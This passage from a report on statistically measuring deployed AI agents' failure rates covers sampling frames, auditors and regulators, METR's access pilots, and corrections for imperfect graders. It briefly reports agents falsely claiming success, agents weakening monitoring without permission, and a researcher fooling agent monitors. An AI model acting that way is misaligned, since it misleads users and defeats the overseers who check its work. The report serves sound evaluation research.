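These rates have a known denominator and include failures whether or not a user complained. But they are measured per reply. If each reply in a ten-reply conversation independently had the same 259.1 in 100,000 chance of falsely claiming to have finished a task, about 2.6% of those conversations would contain such a claim.

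The frame also omits most agent work in businesses. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files. A conversation in which someone uploaded a spreadsheet of refunds for ChatGPT to check, for example, could not have been sampled.

The same researchers also drew about 120,000 step-by-step records of agents' actions from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They sampled uniformly at random from the traffic for which they had the complete state of the code, and used the records mainly to test whether a model could realistically imitate the responses of an agent's tools. These records are closer to agent runs than the ChatGPT replies are, but they cover only one AI company's staff. Anthropic's random sample of API tool calls covers many more businesses, but Anthropic used it to measure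 risk and autonomy rather than mistakes.

Several studies of coding agents use whole sessions but not random samples. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a dataset of sessions from developers who opted in to sharing them, and 87.5% of the sessions are rated 50 or higher for success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. It warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

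Tang and colleagues combined SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had left in public code repositories, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They did not select the sessions from a larger sampling frame, so the probability that a given session was included is unknown, and for most private code it is zero.

Tang and colleagues also count a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. If she fixed the code herself without objecting, they record no failure. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed a sample of public ChatGPT conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in the vast majority of failures. SWE-chat's developers may object more often than most, since the most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker" who meticulously corrects the agent's work. A study of insurance claims could not rely on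 such objections, so its reviewers would have to check each selected claim against the policy.

### Who could run the study

A national statistical agency is the obvious choice to select the firms, because it already has the register and experience with confidential business data. Its staff would need help from specialists to judge the runs. For example, deciding whether an agent applied the right deductible requires someone who understands insurance.

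Auditors could provide some of that help. They already test samples of a company's transactions against its accounts, so they could find errors like the lamp refund. But each auditor sees only its own clients, who also pay its fees. The agency could choose the firms itself, so that auditors couldn't offer only their best-run clients, and require the auditors to use a common method.

An insurer that covers agent failures could require policyholders to give it access to a sample of their runs. Firms would have a strong reason to agree, but the results would describe only firms that wanted cover and could get it. The insurer could also keep the results private and use them to set prices.

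EU regulators might also obtain random samples through post-market monitoring, in which a provider keeps collecting data about a system after putting it on the market. Article 72 of the AI Act requires this of providers of high-risk systems, and Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that both call for data collection and analysis but don't specify an analytical method. A provider could therefore analyse the complaints it receives and never draw a random sample.

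The EU could fill this gap by issuing guidance asking each provider to examine a random sample of runs every quarter and report the number of runs, the number of failures and the sampling method. The provider of a hiring agent would still need employers' cooperation to learn what happened to the applicants. The high-risk rules would probably still not cover ordinary refund agents.

Some AI companies have voluntarily opened up to independent evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed whether agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and did not study failure rates. Drawing a random sample of agent runs would require more access than the pilot's terms allowed.

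| | METR's pilot | A random-sample study |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about use and monitoring | A complete list of runs and full records of those selected |
| Withdrawal | Companies could leave silently until they approved the use of their information | Firms might leave, but the study would publish how many did |
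| Redaction | Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information | Firms could stay anonymous but could not remove failures from the count |
| Publication | Companies saw a draft a week early but had no right to approve the report | The same |

The right to leave silently would be the most damaging term for a failure-rate study. If 200 firms joined and the 40 with the worst results silently withdrew, readers would see what looked like a complete sample of 160. METR says that its pilot was not designed for robust accountability, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A failure-rate study could accept that last restriction because it can publish a sector-wide rate without naming any firm.

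The companies did accept a public report that they could not veto, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. Anthropic went further in a separate project, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by letting a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks with access to its internal systems. The researcher tested the software that monitors Anthropic's own agents and could disable or fool it with modest effort. An evaluator with similar access could draw a random sample of internal runs, but the sample would cover only the AI company's own use. To measure failures at a bank or an insurer, the evaluator would need the same access there.

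## Counting failures in a sample when graders make mistakes

After runs are sampled at random, a grader still has to decide whether each one failed. Having people grade 100,000 runs at $10 each would cost $1 million, so at that scale a language model usually does most of the grading. A larger sample does not cancel out the model's mistakes, because a grader that wrongly fails 2% of good runs will do so at any sample size.

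### Sensitivity, specificity and rare failures

A grader's sensitivity is the share of failed runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of successful runs that it passes. The runs it flags therefore include both real failures and false alarms:

**share flagged = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)**

Solving this for the failure rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to correct the results of disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models:

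**failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of runs, the corrected failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 1.28%. In 100,000 runs, the grader would catch 1,026 of 1,282 failures and flag 1,974 successful runs, so about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the specificity:

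| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3.75% |
| 99% | 2.53% |
| 98% | 1.28% |
| 97% | 0% |
| 96% | −1.3% |

At 97% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A negative rate is impossible, so getting one means the assumed specificity doesn't fit the data. Sensitivity matters much less here. Changing it from 80% to 70% or 90% would move the corrected rate only to 1.47% or 1.14%.

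When failures are rare, a grader with even a tiny false-alarm rate can flag more successes than failures. To know the grader's specificity (the share of successful runs it correctly passes) to within half a percentage point, people would have to check it against about 3,000 successful runs. Even then, the corrected failure rate could be from 0.6% to 1.9%.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected the result of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was so large mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

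Automatic graders of agents differ widely in their false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs they flag as failures. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares five graders. One that checked each step with a 14-billion-parameter model flagged no clean runs, one that used an 8-billion-parameter model flagged all of them, and one that looked only at the outcome flagged a third. The 95% interval for the grader that flagged none still reaches 4%, and a false-alarm rate of 3% would account for every flag in the example above.

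The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a test on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper applied those error rates to 65,704 pairs. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%, so if the failure rate were 1%, false alarms could greatly outnumber real failures.

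Reusing error rates is also risky, because a grader may judge one system's work less accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect grading (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result that ranked them in the wrong order.

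An insurer could make this mistake when it replaces its claims agent. Suppose the grader passes 98% of the old agent's correctly handled claims but only 97% of the new agent's, perhaps because the new agent writes longer explanations. If the new agent never fails, the grader will flag 3% of its claims, and a correction based on the old specificity will give a failure rate of 1.28%.

No correction can help when the grader flags nothing. The Rogan-Gladen formula, for example, can then return only zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations instead of real customers' conversations. The automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

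The fault lay partly in how the company used the grader's output. The language model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software didn't use these notes. It marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged runs

Two-phase sampling can estimate failures without knowing the grader's error rates in advance. An automatic monitor first flags some of the runs, and people then audit a random sample of the flagged runs and another of the unflagged runs. If the people grade correctly, the estimate is unbiased no matter how badly the monitor sorts the runs.

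| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Runs audited | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures found | 200 | 4 |
| Runs represented by each audited run | 10 | 495 |
| Estimated failures | 2,000 | 1,980 |

The total is 3,980 failures in a million runs, or about 0.40%. A rough 95% interval is 0.20% to 0.59%, and nearly all of its width comes from the four failures among the unflagged runs. A fifth such failure would have raised the estimate to 0.45%. The rough method works poorly for such a small count, and using an exact interval for the four failures would move the range to about 0.25% to 0.71%.

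A firm that audited only flagged runs would miss half the failures. Audits of unflagged runs are also more useful for estimating the failure rate, even though reviewers would find a failure in only one of every 500, compared with one in five flagged runs. Moving 750 of the 1,000 flagged audits to the unflagged group would narrow the margin of error from about 0.20 to 0.17 percentage points at no extra cost.

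A monitor that misses half the failures does not improve precision much. Auditing 3,000 runs drawn at random from the whole million would give a margin of error of about 0.23 points. If the monitor caught 90% of failures while flagging the same number of runs, the original two-phase design would have a margin of 0.09 points.

Language models can be poor monitors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim success after failing a task. When each method flagged 10% of runs on a test called tau2-bench, a small trained detector found 72% of the false successes, while the strongest language-model grader found 13%, close to the roughly 10% that random flagging would have found. Half of the trained detector's flags were false alarms, so people would still need to check the runs it flagged.

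Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, used a similar design on a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. Fixed rules checked all 4,393 sessions, and Claude Opus 5.5 then graded a sample of 107 that over-represented difficult ones. The full set of checks flagged 55 of the 107, but the rules for technical failures had flagged only six. No person checked the model's grades, so nobody knows how many of the 55 were real failures.

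Ren and Ahn also found that their grader had read only about 6% of the text in long reports, because the first version of their system cut out the middle. Based on the shortened text, the grader passed about 90% of reports as free of contradictions. When it read 20 reports in full, it passed only one.

### Many machine labels, corrected by a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the model's grades in the estimate itself. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The model grades every run, people grade a small random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the model's overall result:

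**estimate = share the model flags overall − (share it flags in the sample − share people fail in the sample)**

Suppose an insurer's agent settles 100,000 claims, and people grade 2,000 of them at random. They find 28 failures, or 1.4%. A grading model flags 62 of the same claims, or 3.1%, so it overstates the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Its flags include 22 of the 28 failures. The model flags 3.0% of the other 98,000 claims, and subtracting the 1.7 points gives a corrected rate of 1.3%.

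| Method | Estimated failure rate | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's grades, uncorrected | 3.0% | 0.11 |
| People's grades alone | 1.4% | 0.51 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.3% | 0.85 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.3% | 0.67 |
| PPI++ | 1.4% | 0.44 |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is the furthest from the truth. Basic prediction-powered inference does worse than ignoring the model's grades, because the 46 claims on which the model and the people disagree add noise. PPI++, a refined version, adjusts how much weight the model's grades get. The best weight here is about a third, which gives a result as precise as grading about 2,700 claims by hand.

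Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen whenever the grader is imperfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as either. For yes-or-no grades, the most efficient estimate amounts to the two-phase calculation, in which researchers estimate the failure rate separately for flagged and unflagged runs and weight each rate by the size of its group.

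They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted people's choices for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The researchers used a random 10% of the human choices to correct the predictions, repeated this 1,000 times, and checked how often a 90% interval contained the true result.

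| Method | How often the interval contained the truth | Width of the interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| Uncorrected | As low as 0% in some cases | Not reported |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27–30 |

These results are strong evidence against using uncorrected grades, but weaker evidence that the model's grades saved any human work. A standard interval from the 41 to 49 human choices alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the model's grades seem to have added little or no precision. Chen and colleagues' simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%, far above the failure rates in the examples here.

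Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation between a model's grades and people's should be at least 0.4, and that a model below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the insurance example, the squared correlation is about 0.27, which fits the modest gain from PPI++.

Arawjo also warns that close agreement between a model and human graders does not justify skipping the correction. The insurer's model and its human graders agree on 97.7% of claims, yet the model's failure count is more than twice theirs. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but a study of rare failures needs many more. At a failure rate of 1.4%, 15 randomly chosen claims have an 81% chance of containing no failures.

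Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that researchers fix the sampling method in advance. If reviewers instead picked more claims of whatever type had just produced a failure, the correction could be biased unless they used a version designed for that kind of sampling.

### When human graders disagree

All these corrections depend on the human grades being correct. In the two-phase example, if reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 successful runs as failures, about two of the four failures found among the unflagged runs would be false alarms, and the true rate would be closer to 0.30%. If reviewers raised no false alarms but recognised only 75% of real failures, the true rate would be about 0.53%.

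Even a prepared answer key can be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a manual check of 20 agent test environments that found one with an incorrect expected value and six with either an incorrect value or an ambiguous output format.

A study can measure disagreement by giving the same runs to two people who cannot see each other's grades. Zhang and colleagues did this with 80 conversations from the ordering agent. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations (19%) and the other in nine (11%). They agreed on 72 of the 80 (90%), but mostly because defects were uncommon. Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.61 on the scale used in the study of X posts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a defect.

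A specialist could settle such disagreements, and a study should report the failure rate under each grader as well as the final rate. In the two-phase audit, second reviewers should check all four failures among the unflagged runs and a random sample of the runs that the first reviewers passed. Checking only the failures would remove false alarms but would not find the failures that the first reviewers missed.

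*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains how epidemiologists can also estimate a disease rate without treating any test as perfect. These methods need assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. Two reviewers who read the same incomplete log may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make both look more accurate than they are.

### What the log cannot settle

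Some failures, such as the lamp refund, leave no evidence in the log, so even a perfect grader cannot find them. Some harm also appears only later. An allergy missing from a patient's records may not matter until a doctor prescribes the wrong drug months afterwards.

Researchers can correct for this by following up a random subsample of runs with the people affected, after enough time for problems to appear. Suppose they follow up 1,000 of the 1,996 unflagged runs that reviewers passed and find that three failed. Applying that 0.3% rate to all of the roughly 988,000 such runs gives nearly 3,000 more failures, which raises the overall rate from 0.40% to about 0.69%. Because this estimate rests on only three failures, the number of additional failures could plausibly be anywhere from 600 to 8,600.

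The researchers need to ask about facts, because people may not know that anything went wrong. A policyholder who received $180 too little might say she was satisfied. The researchers could ask her for the original bill and recalculate the payment from her policy. For the lamp refund, they could ask the customer how many lamps she sent back and compare her answer with the stock count. The researchers should follow up with people who don't reply, as they should with firms that refuse to take part.

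User behaviour can offer an easier way to spot likely failures. When users of Ren and Ahn's agent returned after a failed session, their next session repeated the earlier request in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a successful one. Ren and Ahn treat the outcome as unknown when a user never returns, since people may leave because the agent failed them. But repeated requests reveal only failures that users noticed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching each user's complaint to the record of the run, which could help reviewers recognise similar failures that drew no complaint.

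Some disputes are about what the user wanted. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clear the refund backlog", and it approves every request. The log records the instruction and the approvals, but not whether she expected the agent to reject doubtful claims. Researchers can ask her, but her answer may change once she learns what the refunds cost. An agent's intent is even harder to establish, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to judge it from transcripts.

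Reviewers should record these cases separately. If 50 of the 200 failures found among the flagged runs depended on a disputed instruction, they would represent 500 of the estimated 3,980 failures. The study could then report a failure rate of 0.35% without the disputed cases and 0.40% with them.
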